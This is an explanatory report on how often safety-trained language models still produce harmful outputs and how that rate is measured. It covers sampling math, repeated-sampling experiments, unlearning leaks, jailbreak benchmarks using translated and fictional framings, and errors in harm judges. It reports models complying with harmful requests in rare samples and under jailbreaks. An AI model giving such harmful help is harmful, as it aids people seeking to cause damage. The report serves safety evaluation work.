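# Low-probability harmful outputs in safety-trained language models and how their rate is measured

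## Harmful outputs as probabilities

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers of chat assistants first train a model on a large body of writing, then give it safety training so that it refuses, or steers away from, requests for harmful material. Safety training makes harmful answers rarer but not impossible. A model that declines a request the first time may comply with the same request the thousandth time. The residual rate is the probability of a harmful output that remains after safety training, given a stated set of prompts, sampling settings and rule for what counts as harmful. Even a small residual rate matters when many people use a system. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) note in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* that a one-in-a-million failure is a large risk when users send billions of queries.

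### From tokens to whole answers

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary from the prompt and the answer so far, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software picks a token, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text, until it picks a token that marks the end of the answer.

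The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product. For a prompt c and an answer x made of tokens x₁ to xₙ,

P(x | c) = P(x₁ | c) × P(x₂ | c, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | c, x₁ … xₙ₋₁).

An answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks fast as the answer gets longer. If every token in a 200-token answer had probability 0.9, the answer would have a probability of about 7 in ten billion. Any particular long answer is therefore unlikely, whether it is a refusal or a harmful answer. Safety depends on the total probability of all the answers that count as harmful, in all their wordings.

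The same prompt gives different answers because the software usually picks each token at random, in proportion to its probability, and each pick affects the probabilities of later tokens. Suppose a model opens its reply to a harmful request with a refusal 99% of the time and with the word "Here" 1% of the time. If half of the replies that open with "Here" comply, the probability of a harmful answer is 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.5%. Most people who send the request once will see a refusal and conclude that the model refuses it.

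Listing every possible answer to find this total works only in toy cases. Zhao and colleagues built one in which a small model, DistilGPT2, wrote at most two tokens after a single fixed prompt. They could compute the total probability of bad outputs exactly with about 50,000 evaluations. With the same vocabulary, a 200-token answer has more than 10⁹⁰⁰ possible forms, so in practice testers have to estimate the total from samples.

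### Greedy decoding, temperature and truncation

Decoding is the step that turns next-token probabilities into an actual token, and the user or the operator of the model controls it. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so each prompt has one fixed answer. Sampling draws a token at random, and a setting called the temperature, T, determines how strongly the draw favours high scores:

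probability of token v = exp(score of v ÷ T) ÷ sum of exp(score ÷ T) over all tokens.

A temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution and one above 1 flattens it. As T approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding.

Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex*, illustrate the settings with a vocabulary of three tokens, a, b and c, whose scores are 3, 2 and 0. The formula gives these probabilities:

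| Setting | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.879 | 0.119 | 0.002 |
| Temperature 1 | 0.705 | 0.259 | 0.035 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.547 | 0.331 | 0.122 |
| Temperature 1, two most probable tokens only | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0 |

If c were the first token of a harmful answer, raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2 would make that opening more than fifty times as likely without changing the model.

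*Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2019) observes that a softmax never gives any word a probability of exactly zero. This holds at any temperature above zero, because the exponential of a number is always positive. A string's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so every possible string also has a nonzero probability. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) draws this conclusion even for token strings that the model's own tokeniser would never produce. Training that leaves the softmax in place therefore cannot bring the probability of a harmful answer to zero. However, this doesn't establish whether the probability is 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁴⁰, and the latter is as good as zero for any practical purpose.

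Truncated sampling gives some tokens a probability of exactly zero. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, discards the others and rescales the remaining probabilities. Top-p (nucleus) sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced top-p sampling because the tens of thousands of improbable tokens, taken together, came up often enough to make text incoherent. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) checked human-written texts against five open models and found that truncation would exclude about 8% of the tokens in those texts, both at k = 50 and at p = 0.9.

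Truncation can raise or lower the risk of a harmful output. In the three-token example, it removes c and raises the probability of b from 0.259 to 0.269. A harmful opening that is just inside the permitted set likewise becomes slightly more likely.

A residual rate therefore depends on both the model and its decoding settings. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sampled Llama 2 at temperature 0.8 with k = 40 and p = 0.9. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used temperature 1.0. Rates from the two papers would not be comparable even for the same model and prompts. A published temperature may also not fully describe the decoding settings. Temperature alone removes no tokens, but, as Garcés Arias and colleagues point out, a text-generation library's default settings can add truncation.

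### What safety training changes

Developers use several safety-training methods, often one after another. In supervised fine-tuning, they write or collect examples of harmful requests with suitable refusals, then adjust the model to make the tokens of those refusals more probable. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse. Some versions, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), directly raise the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) describes the steps of reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank the model's outputs, and developers train a second model, the reward model, on the rankings. The language model then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable.

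Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, to keep the text fluent and varied. The penalty grows with the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. With it, the best attainable model has a simple form:

new probability of an answer = old probability × exp(β × reward) ÷ a constant,

where a larger β means a weaker penalty. Take a prompt on which harmful and harmless answers were equally likely before training, and suppose that β × reward is 10 units lower for every harmful answer. The odds of harm fall by a factor of e¹⁰, to about 1 in 22,000. That is a large reduction, and it is still a multiplication of a positive number by another positive number. Real training only approximates this ideal.

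The theory in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay, 2026) assumes that training reweights outputs in this way, so the model can still produce anything it could produce before, at a lower probability. This assumption always holds for a softmax without truncation, but truncated decoding can violate it.

Another reason to expect some probability of harmful outputs to remain after training is that reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a bad answer only when the model generates that answer during training, as Zhao and colleagues explain. As bad answers become rarer, training corrects them directly less often. Their probability can still fall indirectly, because good answers become more probable or because the model generalises from similar bad ones. In the two-token experiment, standard reinforcement learning cut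 the probability of bad outputs quickly at first and not much further after that. The experiment shows that this mechanism can operate, but it is too small to show how strongly the mechanism affects a commercial assistant.

*Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that training makes undesired outputs less likely by default but does not check any particular output when the model runs.

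### Three rates

To turn this into a number, testers need a judge (a classifier, a model or a person) that labels each answer harmful (1) or not (0). We write h(x; c) for the label of answer x to prompt c, and assume for now that the judge makes no mistakes.

Query-level risk is the probability that one sampled answer to one fixed prompt is harmful. Angell and colleagues define it as

Q(c) = P[h(x; c) = 1], with x sampled from the model's answers to c,

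which is the sum of P(x | c) over all harmful answers x.

The average rate is the query-level risk averaged over a stated distribution of prompts. If D(c) is the share of prompt c in that distribution,

R = sum over all prompts of D(c) × Q(c).

This is also the probability that a randomly chosen prompt, answered once, produces a harmful output, which is how Dutt and colleagues define their harmful rate. Changing D changes R even when the model stays the same, so an average rate has no clear meaning without a description of the prompts.

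The at-least-one rate is the share of prompts that yield one or more harmful outputs in k samples. If a prompt has risk p, one answer is harmless with probability 1 − p, and k independent answers are all harmless with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. Hence

P(at least one harmful output in k samples) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ,

and the expected at-least-one rate is the average of this quantity over the prompts. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of p = 0.01, where the probability climbs from 1% for a single attempt to about 60% for 90 attempts. They also stress that the attack success rate, the usual headline figure in tests of model safeguards, is commonly of this type: a fraction of requests and not of responses. A reader who takes "50%" to mean that every second answer was harmful may be wrong by orders of magnitude.

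The formula requires independent samples with a constant p, such as responses to the identical question asked in a fresh conversation each time. It does not apply when an attacker rewrites the prompt after each refusal, because p then changes from one attempt to the next.

For small values of k × p, the formula gives a probability of roughly k × p, which is also the expected number of harmful outputs. The two values diverge as k × p approaches 1. In a footnote, Angell and colleagues mistakenly treat the probability of at least one harmful output as 1 for a million queries that each carry a one-in-a-million risk. The expected number is 1, but the probability of at least one is about 63%, because some sets of a million queries will produce none and others two or three.

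The three rates depend on two separate sources of variation: which prompts arrive, and which answer the model samples for each. Angell and colleagues argue that existing evaluations mostly explore variation in prompts, by collecting or searching for many different ones, and take only one or a few answers to each. Sampling one answer to each of a thousand prompts takes about as much compute as sampling a thousand answers to one prompt, but it estimates an average rate rather than a query-level risk.

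### A worked example

Take ten equally common prompts. Nine have a query-level risk of 0.00001 and the tenth has a risk of 0.01. The average rate is

(9 × 0.00001 + 0.01) ÷ 10 = 0.001009,

or about 0.1%. The tenth prompt accounts for 99% of it.

With 1,000 samples per prompt, the tenth prompt is almost certain to produce a harmful output, and each of the other nine has about a 1% chance. The expected at-least-one rate is therefore (1 + 9 × 0.01) ÷ 10, or about 11%. The same model and prompts thus give two correct figures that differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

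Two sets of prompts can have the same average rate but different at-least-one rates. In the last column below, the ten prompts have the same average, 0.001009, but the risk is spread evenly across them.

| Samples per prompt | At-least-one rate, one risky prompt | At-least-one rate, equal risks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 6.4% | 9.6% |
| 1,000 | 10.9% | 63.6% |
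| 10,000 | 18.6% | over 99.9% |
| 100,000 | 66.9% | over 99.9% |

The last column shows 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ with p set to the average rate. When prompts differ in risk, this calculation overstates the at-least-one rate because each prompt counts only once, however many harmful answers it produces. Here, the calculated rate is almost six times the actual rate at 1,000 samples.

Greedy decoding returns one fixed answer to each of these prompts, so if all ten are refusals, the result is 0 out of 10 however often the tester repeats the run. That result does not set an upper limit on the risk. A harmful greedy answer does not prove that the risk is high either, because choosing the most probable token at each step can still produce an answer that is unlikely overall.

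Random sampling helps only if the tester draws enough answers. A tester who draws one answer per prompt has a 99% chance of seeing no harmful output. With 100 answers per prompt, or 1,000 in total, that chance is still 36%.

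## Evidence that harmful outputs survive safety training

### How far training lowers the rate

Current assistants refuse nearly all openly harmful requests at the first attempt, but it is hard to tell how much of this is due to safety training. A clean comparison would give the same prompts to one model before and after safety training, with the same decoding settings and the same judge. Zhao and colleagues followed a single model through training in this way, but only in their two-token experiment. In their launch system cards (safety reports), Anthropic and OpenAI instead compare each new model with its predecessors. The models usually differ in much more than their safety training, so these comparisons do not isolate its effect.

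Anthropic has versions of its models with less safety training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on September 22, includes a test in which a "helpful-only" variant runs a simulated covert influence operation. The test measures how capable the model is, not how often the normal version complies.

Anthropic's single-turn harmless response rate is the share of harmless responses to direct requests that clearly violate its usage policy. Testers score one response to each request, so the remaining share is the average harmful rate across Anthropic's own prompts. The *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports a harmless rate of 98.76%, plus or minus 0.29 percentage points, for Claude Opus 4.1. If that margin is a 95% confidence interval and the responses are independent, about 5,500 responses were scored. The harmful share was 1.55% in standard mode and 0.94% with extended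 thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it answers.

Secondary accounts give figures for some later models. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety*, a commentary, reports 99.78% for Opus 4.5 and describes the evaluation as saturated. *Section 8*, a summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, reports 97.84% for Mythos Preview and about 99.2% for Opus 4.6.

| Model | Harmless responses | Harmful responses per 1,000 |
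|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 98.76% | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99.78% | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 99.2% | about 8 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 97.84% | 22 |

These figures don't form a trend, because Anthropic sometimes revises the prompts. The evaluation for Mythos Preview, for example, had a new category for illegal and controlled substances.

A newer model is not always safer than its predecessor. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 had a slightly lower rate of harmless responses than Opus 5 in single-turn tests, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. In longer conversations, Opus 5.5 did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations. When Anthropic tested it as an agent in coding and computer-use settings, without the additional safeguards used in production, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model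 in the comparison. In its July 2026 tests of Opus 5, Anthropic also found that the model handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) includes safety instructions, than through the programming interface without a system prompt.

The main safety benchmarks in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 3, 2026) consist of conversations modelled on difficult cases from real use, in which existing models did not yet give ideal responses. OpenAI ran these benchmarks without system-level safeguards and warns that the error rates are not representative of average traffic. Astra did as well as or better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all the safety evaluations. OpenAI also tests jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. On a set of cyber jailbreaks, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports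 a refusal rate of 91.5% for Astra and 59% for Sol. The share of requests not refused thus fell almost fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%.

Part of such an improvement can come from the choice of prompts. OpenAI built the fixed jailbreak set in its system card with attacker models instructed to break earlier GPT models, and it notes that it therefore expects lower refusal rates from those models. Chance can add to this effect. If a model fails on a prompt 30% of the time and testers add the prompt to their set after seeing one failure, the same model will pass the retest 70% of the time without any further training. However, OpenAI took half of the prompts in each of these evaluations from an attacker that it had not used to generate training data, which makes it less likely that Astra had merely learned to recognise particular attacks.

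As in the earlier ten-prompt example, an average rate doesn't show how failures are spread across prompts. With 0.22% of Opus 4.5's answers harmful, sampling each prompt 1,000 times could produce at least one harmful answer for anywhere from 0.22% to about 89% of the prompts. Testers have to sample the same prompts many times to narrow that range.

### Ten thousand answers to each prompt

Angell and colleagues tested five open models on the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, without using jailbreaks. A typical request is for help writing a phishing email. The models were the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Phi-4 and Olmo-3-7B, and their developers had given all five safety training.

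For every prompt, Angell and colleagues generated one greedy answer and sampled 10,000 more at temperature 1.0, keeping the prompt and decoding settings fixed. This produced 15.65 million sampled answers across the five models. The researchers counted an answer as harmful if a judge model fine-tuned for StrongREJECT scored it 0.75 or higher on a scale from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25.

| Model | Prompts with a harmful greedy answer | Prompts with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 | Increase | Lowest average rate that fits |
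|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% | 6-fold | 0.053% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% | 46-fold | 0.013% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% | 40-fold | 0.010% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% | 27-fold | 0.003% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% | 60-fold | 0.002% |

The first two columns of percentages are the published results. With greedy decoding, Olmo-3-7B produced a harmful answer to only one of the 313 prompts (0.3%). With 10,000 samples per prompt, it produced harmful answers to 56 of them.

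A high at-least-one rate can go with a low average rate, so the last column uses these results to calculate a lower limit on the average, ignoring sampling error. If every prompt carried the same risk p per query for Llama-3.1-8B, then 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 0.74 gives p = 0.000135, or about one harmful answer in 7,400. If the risk differs between prompts, the average must be higher to produce the same 74.0%, and it could be far higher if some prompts often produce harmful answers.

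A prompt that produces no harmful answers in 10,000 samples still has some risk of producing one. A prompt with a risk of 1 in 100,000 per sample would pass this test about 90% of the time.

The greedy and sampled columns differ in both decoding method and number of answers, so comparing them mixes two effects. However, Angell and colleagues also counted the affected prompts as samples accumulated at a fixed temperature of 1.0, and the count rose steadily for all five models. The number of samples therefore matters independently of the decoding method. False alarms by the judge could inflate the counts. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, those errors alone would mark about 63% of the prompts as affected.

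Repeated sampling also changed the ranking of the models. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tie at 1.6% under greedy decoding. Angell and colleagues report that Llama at first gave harmful answers to fewer prompts than Qwen, but that the order changed after 1,000 samples per prompt. At 10,000 samples, Llama was ten percentage points worse. A buyer who compared the two on a few answers per prompt could therefore pick the model that fails on more prompts in heavy use. This ranking is based on the number of prompts with at least one failure, and a ranking by average rate could differ.

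These are small open models, and the four whose names state a size have between 1 and 8 billion parameters. To save computation, Angell and colleagues also limited the study to single-turn requests and to models that answer without a separate reasoning stage. There is no obvious way to extrapolate the results to frontier models. Size alone does not determine the result, since Qwen2.5-7B failed on more than three times as many prompts as Olmo-3-7B, which is about the same size.

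The harmless response rates above show that recent commercial models still give some harmful answers when each request is tried once, but not how many prompts would produce at least one harmful answer in 10,000 attempts. An OpenAI test comes closer to measuring this. Attackers get n attempts, and the model passes only if it avoids unsafe assistance in all of them. Astra did better than earlier models on this test. However, the attackers adapt to the model's answers over several turns, so their success rate could be higher or lower than that of someone who repeats a plain request. OpenAI also ran its jailbreak tests on the model alone, without the classifiers and other safeguards that can stop some harmful answers in production.

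### Sampling from models that seem to have forgotten

Related evidence comes from research on unlearning, which is training that aims to remove particular knowledge from a model while preserving its other abilities. As in safety training, developers want a class of answers to disappear, and testers have usually checked the result with greedy decoding.

Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, compared greedy answers with sampled ones. One of the models they tested was a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. They asked it questions about the books and counted an answer as a leak if it contained the relevant keyword. Under greedy decoding, the model appeared to have lost the knowledge. Under sampling, the upper confidence bound on the probability of a leak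 was above 10% for 38% of the questions.

With few samples, the upper bound on the leak rate can be high even if the model never leaks. The paper's other tests use 1,024 responses per question. With that many responses, a question with no leaks would have a 95% upper bound of about 0.3%, so a bound above 10% would require a substantial number of leaks.

They also tested several unlearning methods on TOFU, a set of 200 invented author profiles, part of which the model must forget. They measured leakage as the overlap between the model's response and the true answer. For one question, they found pairs of methods with identical greedy scores but clearly different spreads over 1,024 sampled responses. For two of the methods, gradient ascent and gradient difference, the average leakage under sampling matched the greedy score, but individual responses varied considerably around it. A greedy test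 can therefore estimate average leakage accurately and still miss the responses that leak the most.

Scholten and colleagues tested three small models on the 100 harmful behaviours in JailbreakBench, another public benchmark: Phi-1.5, Vicuna-7b-1.5 and Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.3. A classifier estimated the probability that each response was toxic. For all three models, average toxicity over 1,024 sampled responses to a single request was well above that of the greedy response. Sampled responses were also more toxic on average across the full benchmark. These results agree with the later experiment by Angell and colleagues, which used newer models and about ten times as many samples per prompt.

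Scholten and colleagues propose improving unlearning with an extra training term that makes the model's answers less varied on the questions it should forget. If nearly all the probability is on one harmless answer, sampling behaves much like greedy decoding. *Leak@k* (2025) objects that good unlearning should preserve variety while ensuring that the model never samples the sensitive tokens. It also criticises the evaluation for relying on token-level measures, which do not show whether a sampled answer recovers the meaning of the forgotten material. Such measures can also overstate leakage, because an answer can contain the right keyword by accident.

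### Why reinforcement learning slows down

The experiments show that harmful answers remain after safety training, but they don't explain why. One reason, introduced in the previous section, is that reinforcement learning directly corrects a bad output only when the model samples it. We can calculate how much this slows training using a model with only two possible outputs.

Suppose that one output is good and the other bad, and that each has its own adjustable score, or logit. Let p be the probability of the bad output and D the amount by which the reward for the good output exceeds the reward for the bad one. The average reward is then

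J = reward of the good output − D × p.

Policy-gradient training, the standard form of reinforcement learning for language models, changes each score in proportion to its effect on J. Under the softmax, a small increase in the bad output's score raises p at the rate p(1 − p), and a small increase in the good output's score lowers p at the same rate. The bad score therefore falls at the rate D × p(1 − p), while the good score rises at that rate. The difference between them, bad minus good, changes at the rate −2D × p(1 − p). Since p changes by p(1 − p) for each unit of change in that difference,

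dp/dt = −2D × p² × (1 − p)².

Here t is training time, roughly the number of steps multiplied by the step size. One factor of p appears because the model samples the bad output in proportion to p, so it has fewer chances to learn from it when p is small. The other appears because a given change in score has less effect on a probability that is already small.

When p is small, (1 − p)² is close to 1, and the solution starting from p₀ is approximately

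p(t) = 1 ÷ (1/p₀ + 2Dt).

After long training, p falls only like 1/t, so each tenfold reduction takes about ten times as long as the one before. With D = 1, the full equation gives these times:

| Reduction in p | Training time |
|---|---|
| From 50% to 1% | 54 |
| From 1% to 0.1% | 450 |
| From 0.1% to 0.01% | 4,500 |
| From 0.01% to 0.001% | 45,000 |

A developer who watched only the first part of this process would see rapid success. The two-token experiment followed the same general pattern.

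The calculation assumes an exact gradient, averaged over all possible outputs, but actual training estimates the gradient from a batch of samples. If p is 0.0001, a batch of 1,000 answers to the prompt contains no bad output about 90% of the time. One common training method, which Zhao and colleagues used, compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers in its group. In the two-output model, all good answers get the same reward, so if a group contains only good answers, the update is zero and p does not change.

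The average reward is a poor indicator of this. When p falls from 0.1% to 0.001%, the harmful output becomes a hundred times rarer, but J rises by less than one thousandth of D. Zhao and colleagues similarly found that the methods they compared reached nearly identical average rewards, although one, designed to seek out bad outputs during training, left a much lower probability of those outputs.

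The 1/t result applies to plain gradient ascent. Optimisers that enlarge small gradients can reduce p faster, but when training uses sampled outputs, the bad output must still be sampled before the model can learn from it directly.

### Where a KL penalty stops the decline

In the two-output model, p keeps falling, however slowly. With a penalty for drifting from the original model, it stops at a positive value even if training is perfect and lasts indefinitely. Let p₀(y) be the probability of output y before reinforcement learning, p(y) its probability afterwards, r(y) its reward and L the weight of the penalty. Training then maximises

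average reward − L × (sum over all outputs of p(y) × log[p(y) ÷ p₀(y)]),

where the sum is the KL divergence of the new model from the old one. The effect of adding a little probability to output y is

r(y) − L × log[p(y) ÷ p₀(y)] − L.

At the optimum, this quantity must be the same for every output. If it were higher for one output than for another, moving some probability from the second to the first would improve the total. Setting it equal to a constant and solving for p(y) gives

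p(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y) ÷ L) ÷ a constant,

which is the formula from the previous section, with L equal to 1/β. The result is never zero for an output that was possible before training.

Suppose a harmful output has a probability of 0.01 before training, and its reward is 7L lower than that of the harmless alternative. Training then reduces the odds of harm from 0.0101 to 0.0101 × e⁻⁷, or a probability of about 0.000009. A million samples would contain about nine harmful outputs on average. Reducing the probability to one in a billion would require a reward gap of about 16L.

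Developers could increase the gap relative to the penalty by reducing L, but Zhao and colleagues explain that optimizing for reward with too little constraint can lead a model to exploit errors in the reward model.

The formula also implies that much of the harmful probability left after training can come from answers the reward model fails to recognise as harmful. In the same example, suppose the reward model misses 1% of the harmful probability and scores those answers as highly as harmless ones. Before training, the missed answers account for 0.0001 of all outputs. Training reduces the recognised harmful answers to about 0.000009 but leaves the missed ones at about 0.0001. The total is about 0.00011, roughly twelve times as high as with a perfect reward model. Widening the reward gap for the recognised answers would hardly change this total.

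### Shared parameters

Both derivations assume that training can adjust the probability of each output separately. A real language model computes all its probabilities from the same parameters, so an update based on one answer also changes the probabilities of others. Training can therefore suppress harmful answers that the model never sampled. If nearly all harmful answers to a prompt start with the same compliant opening, and training lowers the probability of that opening from 1% to 0.01%, those answers all become a hundred times rarer. The remaining probability may be much lower than the two-output model predicts. It may also be higher, for example if training for helpfulness on harmless requests makes the model more willing to answer harmful ones.

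Training that mainly suppresses the opening of an output can leave the model able to produce the rest. *Leak@k* illustrates this for unlearning with an example in which, once the first sensitive token is sampled, the model assigns sharply higher probability to the sensitive tokens that follow. Similarly, a safety-trained model that has learned to avoid certain openings could refuse almost every time but comply fully in the few samples that start differently.

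Olmo-3-7B gave no harmful answer in 10,000 samples on about 82% of the prompts, and at least one on the rest. The suppression learned in safety training may generalise well to some prompts and less well to others, or the model may have been unlikely to answer most of these prompts harmfully even before safety training. Rates for the safety-trained model alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

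## Deciding which outputs count as harmful

Judges make mistakes, which the rates defined earlier don't account for. Even accurate judges can give different rates if they apply different definitions of harm. Testers therefore have to choose a definition, find out how often their judge misapplies it, and allow for those errors in the result.

### What each scoring rule counts

Early studies often used keyword matching, in which a program searches each answer for phrases typical of refusals and counts the answer as harmful if it finds none. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, notes that this method is reproducible and takes little computation, but that the absence of a refusal phrase is only weak evidence that the model complied. The method counts gibberish as harmful, along with any refusal worded in a way the list doesn't cover. Searching for harmful phrases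 instead can count a refusal as harmful because it quotes the request. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a test in which a string-matching scorer reported many successful attacks, most of which were refusals of this kind.

A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples. Mu explains that general toxicity classifiers suit this task poorly because an answer can be offensive without helping anyone do harm, and a harmful answer can be politely worded. The public benchmark HarmBench has a dedicated classifier that checks whether an answer matches a description of the harmful behaviour. What a classifier counts as harmful depends on its training labels. Nguyen and colleagues used one trained on pairs of answers, labelled by which answer people preferred for its helpfulness and harmlessness. Those labels don't record whether an answer assists with a harmful request.

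A rubric-based judge is a general-purpose language model that follows written scoring instructions. The StrongREJECT rubric asks whether the answer refuses and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. A refusal scores zero. Any other answer scores

(specificity + convincingness − 2) ÷ 8.

An answer counts as harmful if it scores above 0.5, so ratings of 4 and 3 (0.625) count but ratings of 3 and 3 (exactly 0.5) do not. The judge's instructions are to choose the higher rating when in doubt, so borderline answers tend to count as harmful. The instructions also treat an answer with no relevant content as a refusal, which should exclude gibberish. Confident but nonsensical advice can still count as harmful, because neither rating measures whether it would work. The fine-tuned StrongREJECT judge in the 10,000-sample experiment instead gave each answer a single grade for its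 usefulness to a malicious user.

Human reviewers also need a rule for what counts as harmful. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), labellers used a five-point scale and counted partial compliance as harmful. They judged whether the model was trying to comply, so malicious code that would not run could still count. Another team could reasonably require working code. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the right definition depends on the type of harm. A harassing message is harmful in itself, whereas help with a dangerous activity may need to be correct and usable to cause harm.

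| Scoring rule | Incoherent answer | Answer that complies but is useless |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal keywords | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuned classifier | Depends on the training labels | Depends on the training labels |
| StrongREJECT rubric | Should not count | Counts if it seems specific and convincing |
| Human review | Depends on the instructions | Depends on the instructions |

### Fifty requests, one hundred answers each

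Nguyen and colleagues measured how much the choice of scoring rule affects the at-least-one rate. They sent 50 harmful requests, with the wording unchanged, to Llama 2-7B-Chat, an older open model, and generated 100 answers to each at temperature 0.8. They calculated the rate under each rule.

| Scoring rule | Requests with at least one success |
|---|---|
| Refusal keywords | 100% |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 80% |
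| Language model with the StrongREJECT rubric | 50% |
| Informal manual review | about 42% |

In the same study's main benchmark, where the model answered each unchanged request once, all three automated rules gave 0%.

The keyword result shows only that every request received at least one answer without a listed refusal phrase. The researchers inspected examples and found incoherent text that contained words from the request. The 80% also depends on a separate scoring model, which chose the answer that the classifier judged.

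The manual reviewer largely agreed with the rubric judge on the requests it had counted as successes, which suggests that many of these successes were real. However, the reviewer applied a subjective standard, and the researchers call the 42% an informal observation. They also caution that nobody had validated their rubric judge, which used a different underlying model from the original StrongREJECT evaluator, and that they did not repeat the experiment to measure variation between runs. They leave open whether the extra successes come from harmful behaviour that training had made rare or from incoherent outputs that passed the evaluator, although they think the manual review hints at the former.

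Rates measured under different rules do not differ by a fixed factor. In a separate part of the study, which used jailbreaks, the fine-tuned classifier counted 94 of 150 cases with translated requests as successes, and the rubric judge counted 4. Many of the answers in these cases only translated the request back into English. For requests set in fictional scenarios, the classifier counted none and the rubric judge counted 56.

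### How often judges are wrong

Testers describe a judge's accuracy with two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of harmful outputs that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of harmless outputs that it does not flag. The false-positive rate is 1 minus specificity.

Mu compared six automated judges with human labels on two sets of answers to jailbreak prompts. The best, JADES, breaks each harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer on each. Its false-positive rates on the two sets were 5.8% and 3.9%. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a human check found that the automated evaluator had a false-positive rate of 2.3% and missed 23.6% of the harmful answers. It missed 33% in biology but 11.4% in cybersecurity, so a single pair of error rates does not describe it well. The judges in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) missed 16.4% of harmful responses and flagged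 37.9% of safe ones. The benchmark's developers had tuned the judges to miss few harmful responses, accepting more false alarms, and they advise against treating the absolute rates as precise.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* examined the fine-tuned StrongREJECT judge using outputs from four open models, which were given plain requests and several kinds of jailbreak. People labelled 6,642 outputs that the judge had flagged as harmful, and only 1,437 (22%) were. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless outputs.) Nobody labelled the outputs that the judge had passed, so the study cannot show how many harmful ones the judge missed.

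Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced subset of the same outputs. This result does not apply to outputs in general, because StrongREJECT had already flagged everything in the set and the easy refusals were missing. The study also gives a reason to distrust agreement between judges, because for several of the requested behaviours they were nearly unanimous but often disagreed with the human labels.

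### Why errors dominate when harm is rare

If p is the true harmful rate, the share of outputs that a judge flags is

q = sensitivity × p + false-positive rate × (1 − p).

Suppose that p is 0.0001, the judge's sensitivity is 90%, and its false-positive rate is 0.5%, lower than any of the rates above. A million outputs then contain 100 harmful ones, of which the judge flags 90. It also flags about 5,000 of the 999,900 harmless outputs. The measured rate is 0.51%, about fifty times the true rate, and fewer than 2% of the flagged outputs are harmful.

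If further training made harmful outputs ten times rarer, the measured rate would fall only from 0.509% to 0.501%. A developer who looked only at this rate would conclude that the training had almost no effect.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the raw figure from an imperfect judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. With the error rates in this example, the two kinds of error cancel at a true rate of about 4.8%.

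*Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports a case in which false alarms accounted for nearly all of the measured harm. On the 20 prompts that were hardest to break, human reviewers found that only 2 of the 97 outputs flagged by one judge alone were harmful.

False alarms inflate at-least-one rates even more, and the effect grows with the number of samples. The table shows the share of harmless prompts that would receive at least one false flag if errors were independent.

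| False-positive rate | 100 samples | 1,000 samples | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 200 | 39% | 99% | over 99.9% |

In the 50-request study, if the rubric judge had wrongly flagged about 0.7% of harmless answers as harmful, it would have produced the same 50% even if the model had never given a harmful answer. The manual review is the main evidence against this explanation.

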